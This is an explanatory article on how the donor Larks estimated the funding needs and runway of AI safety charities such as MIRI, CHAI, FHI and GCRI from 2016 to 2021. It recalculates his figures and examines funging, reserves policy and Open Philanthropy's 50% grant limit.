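# Larks' runway estimates and the funding needs of AI safety charities

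## How Larks judged funding needs in 2016 and 2017, before the runway estimates

Larks is the pen name of a donor who, from 2016 to 2021, published a yearly comparison of organisations working on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. The comparisons appeared on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site for people who want their money and careers to do as much good as possible. From 2018 each review also estimated runway: how long an organisation could keep operating on the money it held or could count on, usually in years. The reviews of 2016 and 2017 give budgets but no runway. Larks decided case by case whether a charity needed a small donor's money, from what he knew of its other funders and its plans. (The web addresses of these two posts carry the years 2017 and 2018, one later than the year under review.)

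Larks wrote the first review because donations were scarce and he knew of nobody else who had compared the candidates. He compared his role to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and to that of a securities analyst, who studies companies so that investors can choose between them. In 2017 he again drew on finance, arguing that a new organisation should get its first money from people who know it closely and turn to larger pools of money from less expert donors once it has a track record, as start-ups do before going public.

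Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety charities in those years, had already published a long assessment of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that does mathematical research on AI safety. It recommended a $500,000 grant in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about that research. Larks objected that the assessment never compared giving to MIRI with giving to anyone else. He also found its disclosures of personal ties between evaluators and staff painful to read. He had ties of his own to declare: a past internship at MIRI, an unsuccessful or abandoned job application elsewhere in the field, and friends at many of the organisations.

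By one commenter's count, the 2016 review had tied the Forum's most upvoted post ever by the time the next review came out. In *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, an essay posted on the Alignment Forum some years later, the author wrote of being "deeply impressed" by the volume of Larks' work.

### A year's papers against a year's budget

Larks read the papers each organisation had produced over the past year, counting from December to November so that the review could come out before the year ended. He asked what each paper added and whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. He then compared the organisation's output with its spending. He mostly left out conferences and public outreach, because an outsider can rarely tell whom to credit for them.

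One side of the comparison was always Larks' own judgement, so the result was never a number. A health charity can count years of life and a company can count profit, but nobody can measure how far a paper lowers the risk from AI. The result also depended on the period chosen for each organisation. Larks faulted the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge group, for publishing no research online over several years. A CSER staff member replied in 2017 that its first researcher had arrived only in autumn 2015, so the 2016 verdict covered about one year of research.

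Even a perfect version of this comparison would measure the average value of all the money spent so far. A donor is deciding about the next donation, and its value (the marginal value) may be higher or lower than the average. GiveWell (2021) illustrates the difference with an imagined distribution of mosquito nets. The first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. Another $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average cost is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000 per life. GiveWell therefore does not assume that the charity with the lowest average cost per life saved is the best place to give, because that charity may not be able to use more money equally well.

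An invented example illustrates the other terms in this debate. An institute spends $1 million a year and has $1.5 million in the bank, so its runway is a year and a half. It wants to hire one more good researcher, at $200,000 a year, and has no other worthwhile plans to expand.

- If nobody else will pay for the post, the institute has $200,000 of room for more funding: money it could use well beyond what it would receive anyway. The EA Forum's *Room for more funding* ties the idea to diminishing returns, since past averages overstate what further money will do once returns begin to fall.
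- Suppose instead that a large funder has decided to cover whatever part of the $200,000 is still missing in spring. A small donor gives $50,000, and the large funder gives $150,000 where it would have given $200,000. The institute is no better off. This is funging, from "fungibility": one donor's gift leads another to give less. The small donor's $50,000 still does something, but it does it wherever the large funder spends the money it saved.

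Runway is the same year and a half in both versions, and only the second makes the small donor's gift pointless for the institute.

Larks started from an average and looked for reasons to adjust it. One reason put him at odds with Open Philanthropy, which had asked to see papers by MIRI's recent hires because a further grant would pay for more people like them. Larks thought this could plausibly be a mistake. Companies sometimes "buy growth" to hide weakness in their main business. Similarly, a charity's new researchers might each be productive while its founders and older staff slacken because the organisation no longer depends on them. In that case, the hires add less than their own papers suggest. Larks suspected that this was why several effective altruist organisations had grown faster than their results, but he named none of them and gave no figures, so the argument is a conjecture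 based on an analogy with investing.

### Judging need without a figure in years

None of the charities that Larks sent a draft of the 2016 review suggested that it had enough money, so he had to infer need from budgets and from the behaviour of other funders. The two reviews record quite different facts for each organisation. Besides MIRI and CSER, the main organisations were the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the small Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and AI Impacts, a tiny group that studies questions such as when machines might match human abilities.

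| Organisation | Spending in the 2016 review | Spending in the 2017 review | What Larks reported about its finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | about $1.75m | about $1.9m | planned to reach $3.5m in 2019 |
| FHI | about $1.4m | none given | asked Larks to leave it out in 2017 |
| GCRI | about $170,000 | about $117,000 | US Department of Homeland Security grants had ended |
| CSER | none given | about £750,000 a year | had to raise money before its grants ended in 2019 |
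| CHAI | none given | none given | over $5m at its launch; enough money in 2017 |
| AI Impacts | none given | about $60,000 a year | no need in 2016; would hire part-time researchers in 2017 |

OpenAI, then a new research company, apparently had $1 billion in pledges, and Larks doubted that a small gift was best spent there. The Global Priorities Project, an Oxford policy group, was a harder case because a larger charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, had absorbed it. If a donor earmarks $10,000 for such a project, the parent charity can move $10,000 of its unrestricted money from the project to other work, a problem known as funging. The Centre had once guarded against this by dividing its unrestricted donations in proportion to the earmarked ones, but it had dropped the policy, and Larks could no longer see how a donor could ensure that the project gained anything.

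Larks could not judge CHAI by its research, because Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, had founded it only that August. But the center already had over $5 million. Larks reasoned that a small donor would lose little by waiting, because if the center could not produce a substantial amount of research with that sum, more money would probably not help, and if it could, donors could decide a year later after seeing the results.

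Larks also gave the objection that returns to money need not diminish. A research group may achieve little until its funding reaches some threshold. For example, $6 million might attract a critical mass of talented people where $5.9 million would not. In that case, a donor who supplied the last $100,000 would do far more good than the average, and a donor who waited for evidence would leave the center with too little money to produce any.

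According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), the launch grant was $5,555,550 over five years. Russell thought that the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year, if fully funded. The grant alone would last 2.8 to 3.7 years at the first-year rate, but less than ten months at $7 million a year. By this calculation, which Larks did not make, the center was in no danger of closing soon but could still have used much more money later.

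Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce a center without substantial new funding, but its grant had already met that need. To justify a further small gift, a donor would have needed reason to think that a second threshold lay just above the money in hand, and neither Larks nor Open Philanthropy offered one. Open Philanthropy's own forecast also supports waiting. When it made the grant, it recorded a 50% chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. With the main funder that unsure, it was worth waiting a year or two for results. But the argument for waiting does not account for recruitment. Open Philanthropy chose a five-year grant partly because it thought long-term support would make it easier for Russell to hire, and a donor who decides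 each December cannot offer long-term support.

In 2017 CHAI reported that it had enough money for the time being, so Larks did not donate, though he liked its research and its team and said he could imagine donating in later years if it asked. He did not donate to CSER either, although it apparently needed to raise funds to continue at all once its current grants ran out in 2019. That date is the closest either review comes to a runway estimate.

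### Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, by far the largest contribution MIRI had received. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) gives two main reasons. A highly regarded machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted. Open Philanthropy had also made several other grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like an outsized endorsement. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research, based on its advisers' views on balance, but it now aimed to pay for about half of MIRI's budget.

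The $1.25 million was half of what MIRI conservatively expected to be able to use well each year from 2018 to 2020. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy chose half because it usually avoided giving more than 50% of an organisation's money, so that the recipient would not depend on it too heavily. Larks criticised this limit the following year. The increase depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere.

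Larks saw three ways for a small donor to read this. The first was as a match. If Open Philanthropy pays half, each outside dollar in effect brings in another, which is the reverse of funging. Larks added that there were "clearly game-theoretic problems" here but did not spell them out. One such problem is that each side has a reason to hold back and let the other pay. The terms were also looser than those of a match. The yearly sum was fixed, so a $1,000 gift in December 2017 did not trigger another $1,000. MIRI reported only that the funder was open to raising the sum if MIRI could usefully spend more, if that spending looked valuable enough, and if outside support grew as well.

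On the second reading, the grant was a sign of quality for donors who trusted Open Philanthropy's process. It was weak evidence for Larks, because logical induction had been a large part of his reason for recommending MIRI in 2016, and he refused to give credit for the same work two years in a row.

The third reading pointed the other way. If MIRI spent money on its best uses first, and returns fell over a range of several million dollars, a large grant paid for the best uses and left the weaker ones to other donors. How much this mattered depended on how fast MIRI could grow. The grant's yearly instalment of $1.25 million equalled about two thirds of MIRI's 2017 spending but only 36% of the $3.5 million it planned to spend in 2019, leaving $2.25 million to come from savings and other donors. Larks did not say which reading he thought strongest.

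### The choices in rot13

Larks ended each review with his own decision, but encoded it in rot13, a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. He wanted readers to reach their own conclusions first.

In 2016 Larks gave to MIRI and FHI, leaning somewhat towards MIRI, with a smaller gift to GCRI. He was more confident that FHI's work would be useful, but thought nobody else would do MIRI's work if MIRI stopped. In 2017 he made significant donations to MIRI and GCRI and a much smaller one to AI Impacts. He left out FHI because it had asked not to be reviewed, and favored GCRI more than in 2016 because it had published so much on a budget about one sixteenth of MIRI's. He did not disclose the amounts.

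Having ample funds could evidently rule a charity out, as it did with CHAI, but being short of money was not enough to earn a donation. Larks donated to MIRI weeks after it received the largest grant in its history, and gave nothing to CSER, whose grants were due to end.

One reader on LessWrong, where Larks also posted the 2017 review, thought the split made no sense because a separate scheme was offering $1 million in matching funds for gifts to MIRI and nothing for the others. The reader's advice was to give everything to MIRI that year and everything to GCRI the next time. The advice is sound if the matching money would otherwise have gone unspent, which Larks considered only somewhat plausible, and if GCRI could wait. The CSER staff member who had corrected Larks about the centre's history believed GCRI's team was working on "very limited funding horizons", though neither he nor the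 review gave a figure.

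## The runway formula and its use from 2018 to 2020

At the end of 2018 Larks began to estimate runway by dividing the money each organisation had by its budget for the coming year. He called the result "reserves" and treated it as "something of a measure of urgency". A short passage before the estimates explained why charities save and why donors mind. He reused the passage in 2019 and 2020, with a new formula and a more generous view of how much a charity may save.

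### How much a charity should keep in the bank

Charities want reserves so that they can keep going if donations fall. Larks thought this could be reasonable if charities are expensive to create and to close, because a charity without reserves might close by accident when its donors changed their minds. In 2019 he added that a charity has more reason to worry about this risk than a company that sells a product.

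Donors have reasons to prefer smaller reserves. Money that a charity holds in reserve isn't funding research there or anywhere else, and Larks saw no need to pay in advance for work that future donors could fund. He also worried about charities "going rogue", since a charity with ample savings no longer has to convince donors that its work is worth funding.

A charity that always keeps 18 months of spending in the bank instead of 12 leaves the extra six months' worth idle, unless it closes or lets its runway fall. For MIRI, which planned to spend $6.8 million in 2020, the extra would be $3.4 million, more than 13 times GCRI's planned budget for that year. However, the point about future donors assumes that they will give, and charities save because they doubt this.

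In 2018 Larks decided not to give full credence to charities that said they needed money because they wanted more than a year of runway. He thought a year was plenty of time to raise more. The rule applied to appeals to build up savings, so a charity with two years of runway could still ask him to pay for a new researcher.

### From twelve months to eighteen

A commenter on the 2018 review objected that a charity with 12 months of runway and one fundraising drive a year comes close to bankruptcy every year. With 18 months, it would have at least six months to find a solution after a bad drive. The commenter accepted that most organisations could raise money within a year if they did nothing else, but saw value in their not having to worry about it.

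Larks replied that charities receive money in two waves, one in December and one over the rest of the year, and that he asked for their figures just before the December wave. A charity with 12 months of runway at that point could raise nothing that December or in the following year and still be open the next December, when donors could rescue it. The commenter had pictured a charity whose runway peaks at 12 months, after its December drive, whereas Larks meant one with 12 months of runway before the drive.

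Even so, Larks came to think his rule rather unfair, because it made him a "donor-of-last-resort" who held back while other December donors kept the charity going. He agreed that 18 months might be more reasonable, and from 2019 he discounted only appeals for "much more" than about 18 months of runway.

Two commenters on the 2019 review thought this was still too strict. Seth Baum, the head of GCRI, feared that short runways would put off senior people, who often have families and mortgages and could earn more elsewhere. Another commenter argued that a charity with little money in the bank has to look impressive quickly, even if this harms its work, and that charities that refuse are less likely to survive. This argument counters Larks' point about accountability, because the need to convince donors can distort research as well as discipline it.

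GCRI's case gives some support to the worry. It published less in 2019, and told Larks this was partly because it was putting quality ahead of quantity. Larks still donated but wanted to see more from it the next year. He did not reply to either comment, and he left the passage unchanged in his 2020 review. Nobody who commented on that review objected to the runway figures.

### The equilibrium argument

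The 2018 passage also contained an argument about what happens when charities want more runway than donors will tolerate. Suppose a charity spends $3 million a year and holds $3 million. Its donors think one year of runway is enough, but the charity insists on a year and a half.

1. The charity cuts its budget to $2 million, so that its $3 million will last 18 months.
2. The donors now think $2 million is enough and hold back until the reserves have fallen to that level.
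3. The charity cuts its budget again, to $1.33 million, and the donors lower their target again.

Each round cuts the budget by a third, leaving about $400,000 after five rounds. In Larks' version, the overcautious charity's budget eventually falls to zero, and the money goes to groups that turn donations into work sooner. He considered this a good result.

The spiral can continue only if the charity keeps dismissing researchers rather than accept 12 months of savings. Most managers would presumably stop the dismissals long before the end. Donors would also have to consider nothing but runway, and a single large funder content with 18 months would stop the spiral.

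The rule also gives charities an incentive to plan to spend more, which Larks did not discuss. Runway is money divided by planned spending, so a larger planned budget makes a charity look needier. MIRI was above Larks' limit in 2018, and its spending rose from $3.75 million that year to $6 million in 2019 and $7.5 million in 2020.

The argument is more plausible in a weaker form, in which donors who dislike large reserves will shift some money towards charities that spend faster. Whether that is an improvement depends on which charities do better research. Larks left the argument out of the 2019 and 2020 reviews without giving a reason.

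### The formula and its double count

The 2018 formula was:

runway = (cash and grants) / (next year's budget − committed annual funding)

Committed funding means grants promised for coming years but not yet paid. Subtracting it from the budget makes sense because a charity needs savings only for the costs that nobody has promised to cover. But Larks did not say whether the "grants" on the top line of the formula included the same promises, and including them can double the estimated runway.

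A hypothetical charity has $2 million in cash and a budget of $3 million a year. A foundation has promised it $1 million a year for two years. The denominator of the formula is therefore $2 million.

- If the top line leaves out the promised grants, the runway is $2 million / $2 million, or 1.0 year.
- If the top line includes them, the runway is $4 million / $2 million, or 2.0 years.
- In fact the money lasts 1.33 years, if each grant arrives at the start of its year. The cash and the first grant pay for the first year, and the second grant pays for four months more.

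The answer of 2.0 is wrong because it counts the promised money twice, as savings and as a reduction in the budget. The answer of 1.0 is easier to defend because, if the foundation paid in monthly instalments, the cash would run out after exactly a year, and the charity could then cover only a third of its costs. But excluding the promised money from savings can also overstate the runway, when the cash outlasts the foundation's payments. With $6 million in cash, the formula would give 3.0 years, although the foundation stops paying after two years and the money lasts only 2.67.

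It is unclear how often Larks counted grants twice. He wrote that his 2018 figure for CHAI included grants promised but not yet paid, so they were in the numerator, but he did not publish the sums behind it. His figure for MIRI came from MIRI itself. If MIRI got 1.5 years by dividing its savings by its whole budget, subtracting from that budget the $1.25 million a year that Open Philanthropy had promised in 2017 would have raised the result to about 2 years.

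In 2019 Larks stopped subtracting committed funding. The formula became (cash and grants) / (next year's budget), which gives the correct 1.33 years for the invented charity. He used it again in 2020. He also began printing each organisation's money and planned budget so that readers could check the division. He still called the figures "suggestive only".

### The estimates

The table gives Larks' estimates in years, with the budget for the following year in brackets. An asterisk marks an organisation that he then decided to donate to. Ought, in San Francisco, tested ways of breaking hard questions into simple ones as a means of supervising AI. The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) studied how advanced AI might lead to great suffering, and changed its name to the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) helped university research groups with tasks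 that university rules make difficult, such as hiring.

| Organisation | 2018 review | 2019 review | 2020 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 1.5 ($4.8m) | 1.4 ($6.8m) | 2.1 ($6.5m) |
| CHAI | 2* ($3m) | 2.2* ($2.15m) | 1.8* ($2.2m) |
| CSER | 1.25 ($1m) | none given | none given |
| GCRI | none given* | 1.2* ($250,000) | 1.5 ($400,000) |
| Ought | 0.5 ($1m) | 0.7* ($2.5m) | 2.2 ($1.4m) |
| AI Impacts | just over 1 ($360,000) | 0.8 ($325,000) | 0.95 ($200,000) |
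| FRI | 1.5 ($925,000) | 1.4 ($995,000) | 0.6 ($1.8m) |
| BERI | none given | none given | 1* ($2.5m) |

The 2018 column mixes different kinds of evidence. Larks took FRI's figure from a blog post and worked out CSER's from "very rough numbers". GCRI was hard to compare with the others. It had spent about $140,000 that year and wanted to spend about $500,000 a year. It held $280,000, most of it from a donation that had just arrived, which would last two years at the old rate and just over half a year at the new one. Larks also questioned whether it was fair to count the donation, since other organisations had reported their finances earlier in the giving season. He gave no figure, but judged GCRI shorter of money than most.

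Larks never estimated FHI's runway. In 2018 he relied on a three-year grant of $13.4 million from Open Philanthropy, about $4.5 million a year, and on his impression that FHI was shorter of talented people than of money. FHI did not answer his questions about donations in any of the three years. After the 2020 review came out, it told him it could not share the financial information he had asked for but would still appreciate donations. AI Safety Camp, a volunteer-run research programme, did not reply in 2019, and Larks wrote that he would have considered giving to it if he had known more about its finances.

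The figure made little sense for other organisations. The Global Priorities Institute, a group of philosophers and economists at Oxford, told Larks that university rules required it to have the money for a researcher's whole four- or five-year contract before hiring. Such an institute can hold several years of salaries and still be unable to hire anyone else, because it has already committed the money. A single number of years also poorly describes the position of CSER, which reported in 2019 that its runway would begin to shrink in early 2021 and that its last current grant would end by mid-2024.

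Even when Larks could calculate a charity's runway, the figure might not show a difference of this kind. GCRI had 1.5 years of runway in 2020, but it told him that the money for its core work would last only about a year and that funding for outside collaborators raised the average.

### Planned and actual spending

The formula's denominator is planned spending, which can change. Larks published each organisation's spending the following year, so it is possible to recalculate the 2019 estimates using what each one actually spent in 2020.

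| Organisation | Planned for 2020 | Spent in 2020 | Runway on the plan | Runway on actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | $2.5m | $1.2m | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| CHAI | $2.15m | $1.65m | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| AI Impacts | $325,000 | $300,000 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| MIRI | $6.8m | $7.5m | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GCRI | $250,000 | $300,000 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Ought looked as if it would run out of money within nine months. It then hired more slowly than expected and stopped its experiments with human participants, so the same money would have lasted a year and a half. The pandemic made 2020 unusual, but the 2018 plans had been no more reliable. CHAI planned to spend $3 million in 2019 but spent $2 million, and GCRI spent half of its target. MIRI spent $6 million, more than its estimate of $4.8 million. One of its managers explained in the comments that its spending had grown since 2017 mostly because its staff had doubled.

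The funding needs of a small group that hopes to expand are therefore likely to look more urgent than they are. Its plan depends on finding both the people and the money, and if it doesn't find both, its savings will last longer.

### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's 50% limit

A charity's need for small donors also depended on how much its largest funder chose to leave for them. Larks objected that Open Philanthropy limited some of its grants to 50% of what a charity needed (he wrote "50% or 60%" from 2019). He argued that even if other donors filled the gap, the charity would have to spend money on marketing and the donors would have to spend time on research, and that if nobody filled it, good projects would go without funding.

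Some charities presented the limit to their supporters as a donation match. Larks thought matching schemes for a single charity were somewhat dishonest, although he had once funded one himself. He thought it ironic that Open Philanthropy's policy resembled one, since Open Philanthropy had grown out of GiveWell, which criticised donation matching in 2011.

MIRI reported in 2017 that Open Philanthropy did not want recipients to depend on it too heavily. Larks' runway figure does not measure the risk of such dependence. For example, a charity that spends $3 million a year and has $3 million in the bank has a runway of one year by the 2019 formula, however much of its budget comes from one funder. If a funder that pays 90% of the budget leaves and the other donors stay, the charity has to draw $2.7 million a year from its savings, which last 1.1 years. If the departing funder had paid only half,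 the savings would last two years.

His argument against large reserves also supports the limit. He wanted charities to have to convince donors of their value, and a charity that must raise half its budget elsewhere has to convince more than one donor. He did not discuss either point in these reviews.

The objection is strongest where few other donors can judge the work, because raising the second half is then slow and uncertain, and the charity may stay smaller than it should be. The limit required outside donors to do the kind of research found in Larks' reviews, so he was describing a burden he carried himself. But Open Philanthropy did not apply the limit everywhere. In 2019 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, and Larks assumed that the center needed nothing from small donors. By then he had declared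 a conflict of interest and declined to evaluate Open Philanthropy's grants, though he kept his criticism of the limit.

### Where Larks gave

Larks again encoded his decisions in rot13. Decoded, they follow the runway figures only loosely.

In 2018 Larks gave to CHAI and GCRI, and planned to start paying individual researchers for useful work they had already done. CHAI had the longest runway of any organisation with an estimate, but he was impressed by its research and thought it had more room for funding than FHI. He preferred GCRI to CSER because it had perhaps produced as much on a far smaller budget.

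Ought had the shortest runway, at half a year, and got nothing. Larks was torn, but thought it needed funding slightly less than some other groups did. He did not explain why, but it may have been because Ought had applied to Open Philanthropy for a new grant. Ought had told him, though, that it would still have room for more funding after that.

Larks stopped giving to MIRI, which he had supported for many years, because it had decided to keep most of its results secret and he felt he could not in good faith fund work he was unable to read. MIRI's large reserves were an additional reason, but they can hardly have been decisive, since CHAI's would have lasted longer.

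In 2019 Larks chose CHAI, GCRI, Ought and, for the first time, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pools donations and makes grants, many of them to individual researchers. He acknowledged that CHAI's savings might make its need somewhat less urgent, but CHAI and Ought were among the few ways for a small donor to pay for technical work on AI safety. AI Impacts had almost as short a runway as Ought, but he wanted to see the results of its larger projects first.

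Larks chose the LTFF because many of the best large organisations were well funded, and because the fund could reach small projects that a donor like him would never find. The fund's own reserves were not a factor.

In 2020 he planned a significant donation to CHAI, another to the LTFF and probably one to BERI. He wrote that more and more of the best work was happening at places where extra donations seemed unlikely to help, such as FHI, OpenAI and the London AI company Google DeepMind. Among the groups doing first-class technical research, he thought CHAI could most credibly benefit from more money. CHAI had 1.8 years of runway, above his 18-month threshold, while FRI, by then renamed, had 0.6 years and got nothing. He did not mention GCRI in his explanation, though he had given to it in each of the four previous years.

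## The 2021 estimates and the limits of the measure

For his sixth review, which covered research from December 2020 to November 2021, Larks kept the 2019 formula for runway, cash and grants divided by the next year's budget. He was still sceptical only of appeals for much more than about 18 months of runway. But reserves had grown, and two organisations he had supported in earlier years now held enough for about five years or more. Several others were not looking for donations. He attached the phrase "on a very naïve calculation" to most of his estimates.

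### Nine estimates, recalculated

The table lists nine organisations for which Larks published both the inputs and the result. Two are new here. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and an office in Berkeley, and AI Safety Support coaches people who are starting out in the field. The last two columns repeat Larks' division, first with planned spending for 2022 and then actual spending in 2021.

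| Organisation | Cash and pledges | Spent in 2021 | Planned for 2022 | Larks' runway (years) | Recalculated on the plan | On 2021 spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $11m | $1.25m | $1.75m | 6.2 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| MIRI | $30m | about $7.5m | $6m | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Ought | $3.8m | $1.4m | $2m | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GCRI | $600,000 | $415,000 | $350,000 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| AI Safety Camp | $236,000 | $29,665 | $153,400 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
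| BERI | $2.4m | $2.3m | $2m | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Lightcone | $1.9m | $1.3m | $2m | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| AI Safety Support | $440,000 | $170,000 | $650,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| AI Impacts | $340,000 | $240,000 | $650,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Larks' arithmetic is correct. MIRI's printed figures give 5.0 years instead of 5.2, presumably because he divided exact figures and rounded them for print. A budget of $5.8 million, rounded to $6 million, would explain the gap. He makes a more confusing slip in his introduction, where he says he will compare reserves with 2021 budgets. The estimates use 2022 budgets, and for some organisations the choice of year greatly changes the result.

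### What growth plans do to the figure

AI Impacts had the shortest runway of the nine, at half a year. It had shrunk to one or two people for most of 2021 and wanted to hire again, on a budget about twice its previous peak. Its money would run out in the middle of 2022 under that plan, or last until about May 2023 if it hired nobody. AI Safety Camp planned to spend five times as much as in 2021, which gave it a runway of a year and a half. Without that increase, its runway would be eight years.

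BERI, GCRI and MIRI planned to spend less than in 2021, which lengthened their runways. On 2021 spending, BERI would have had the shortest runway of the nine.

A single figure therefore mixes up two things a donor would want to know: how long a charity can keep its present staff, and how much more money it needs to expand. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the first. For the second, subtracting reserves from the planned budget works better than dividing reserves by it. AI Impacts was $310,000 short of its 2022 budget, AI Safety Support $210,000 and Lightcone $100,000, so another $620,000 would have covered a year of all three plans. MIRI held $21 million more than it needed for 18 months. A shortfall in dollars is closer to room for more funding than a number of years is, although it counts as room only if the expansion is worth paying for and nobody else would pay.

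The formula also applies one year's budget to all later years. Larks allowed for this with CHAI, writing that its runway would be close to five years if it grew. A five-year runway implies an average annual budget of $2.2 million, or annual growth between 11% and 12%. CHAI planned to spend 40% more in 2022 than in 2021. At that growth rate, its yearly budgets would be $1.75 million, $2.45 million, $3.43 million and $4.8 million, and the $11 million would run out after about 3.7 years.

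### Where the long runways came from

CHAI's runway of 1.8 years in the 2020 review implied savings and pledges of about $4 million. A grant explains the jump to $11 million. Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's advice, records in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* that CHAI received $11,955,246 over five years from January 2021. If the instalments were equal, about $9.6 million was still to come after the first year, or 87% of the $11 million Larks counted.

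The grant was supposed to let CHAI expand its research and student training. Each equal instalment would be $2.4 million, more than CHAI's budget for 2022. CHAI had planned to spend $2.2 million in 2021 but spent $1.25 million because of the pandemic. Its runway was thus long partly because it had not yet managed to grow.

MIRI's money came largely from cryptocurrency. Its *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced $4.4 million from Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and $15.6 million from an anonymous investor. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the investor's gift per year from 2021 to 2024, and could not spend the remaining $5.6 million until 2025.

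If MIRI used its full allowance in 2021, about $13.1 million of the gift was left that December, 44% of the $30 million. The restriction did not shorten the runway. In each of the next three years, MIRI could cover a $6 million budget with $2.5 million from the gift and $3.5 million from other savings. It could then draw mainly on the last instalment in 2025 and still have $6 million for 2026. But MIRI could not have spent the money much faster. Larks disliked large reserves partly because they leave money idle, and the donor's restriction required MIRI to leave much of the gift unspent for years.

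Judging by MIRI's later figures, the naive estimate of 5.2 years was too high by less than a year. MIRI (2025) reported spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, with the low point in 2022, and expected to spend $7.1 million in 2025. That comes to between $23.3 million and $27.9 million over the four years after Larks' review. Without new income, $2.1 million to $6.7 million of the $30 million would have remained, enough for another three to ten months at the $8 million MIRI projected for 2026. The money would therefore have lasted 4.3 to 4.8 years. The estimate was close because MIRI's spending stayed within a fairly narrow range, but a small group planning to double its staff cannot expect its spending to be so steady.

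MIRI expected to have $10 million at the end of 2025, or 1.25 years of runway by Larks' formula. It wanted at least two years of runway so that it could hire and start long projects with more confidence. It was $6 million short of that goal, but only $2 million short of Larks' 18-month threshold.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the charity's December 2025 appeal raised $3.4 million, including matching funds. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune Open Philanthropy had been advising on, gave $10 million. This fits Larks' view that future donors will pay for future work. But the appeal reached only 57% of its target, and MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money until these two donors came forward.

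### Universities and restricted funds

The Global Priorities Institute again told Larks that runway meant little because Oxford required it to fund contracts in advance. For example, a four-year contract with a salary of £80,000 would require £320,000 before a new researcher could start, regardless of how much the institute already held for existing staff. The institute had spent £1 million of a planned £1.4 million in the 2020–21 academic year and intended to spend £1.8 million in the next.

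CSER planned to spend $1.3 million in 2022, the same as in 2021. Its grants would end at different times between early 2022 and mid-2024, so the money for a post would last anywhere from a few months to two and a half years, depending on which grant paid for it. Larks thought runway was perhaps not very meaningful here either, and gave no figure.

Rethink Priorities, a research group that does much of its work on commission for other charities, had $5.48 million, which would cover 2.6 years at its 2021 spending of $2.1 million. The group estimated its runway at 16 months because it could not use restricted funds to run its operations.

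Even the 16-month estimate was misleading for a donor interested in AI, because only about $400,000 of Rethink Priorities' money was earmarked for longtermism, its work on the distant future, which included AI governance. The organization tentatively planned to spend $1.5 million to $4 million on that work in 2022, so the $400,000 would last between one and three months.

In November 2021 Rethink Priorities said it was funding constrained because it had far more qualified applicants than it could hire. In its strategy for 2022, it estimated that it could effectively spend up to $12.9 million in donations received that year. Its runway was just under Larks' threshold, which did not indicate a funding gap that large. The group then grew quickly and expected to have spent about $7.5 million by the end of 2022. At that rate, all the money it held when Larks wrote, including restricted funds,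 would have lasted less than nine months.

### FHI's unspent money

FHI again gave Larks no figures. He understood that the university had banned FHI from fundraising, which prevented it from sharing financial information, and that FHI had enough money to last until fundraising resumed in the new year. He did not know the reason for the ban and complained that the secrecy made it very difficult to examine FHI as a donor should.

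Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a history by one of the institute's researchers, describes how the institute (FHI) had money it could not use. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020. A large part of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant, which Larks had put at $13.4 million and Sandberg puts at £13.3 million, was never spent, because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped it altogether. One administrator invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

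FHI lost its lead researchers and many junior ones because of the freeze. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI gives 16 April 2024 as the day it closed. Sandberg admits that his account is not unbiased, but the unspent grant alone shows how badly runway could have misled a donor. When researchers leave, spending falls, and the same savings divided by a smaller budget give a longer runway, so FHI could have looked safer every year until it closed.

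### Large funders outside the formula

Larks made no calculation for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank that Open Philanthropy had helped to start in 2019. He noted that it had raised about $50 million from Open Philanthropy during the year ($47 million elsewhere in the review) and assumed that it did not need more. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists $38.9 million over three years, in addition to a grant that January. An article on CSET's website puts the new grant at $42 million and reports that the center could now sustain itself through 2025. By any of these figures, a small donor had no reason to worry about CSET's survival.

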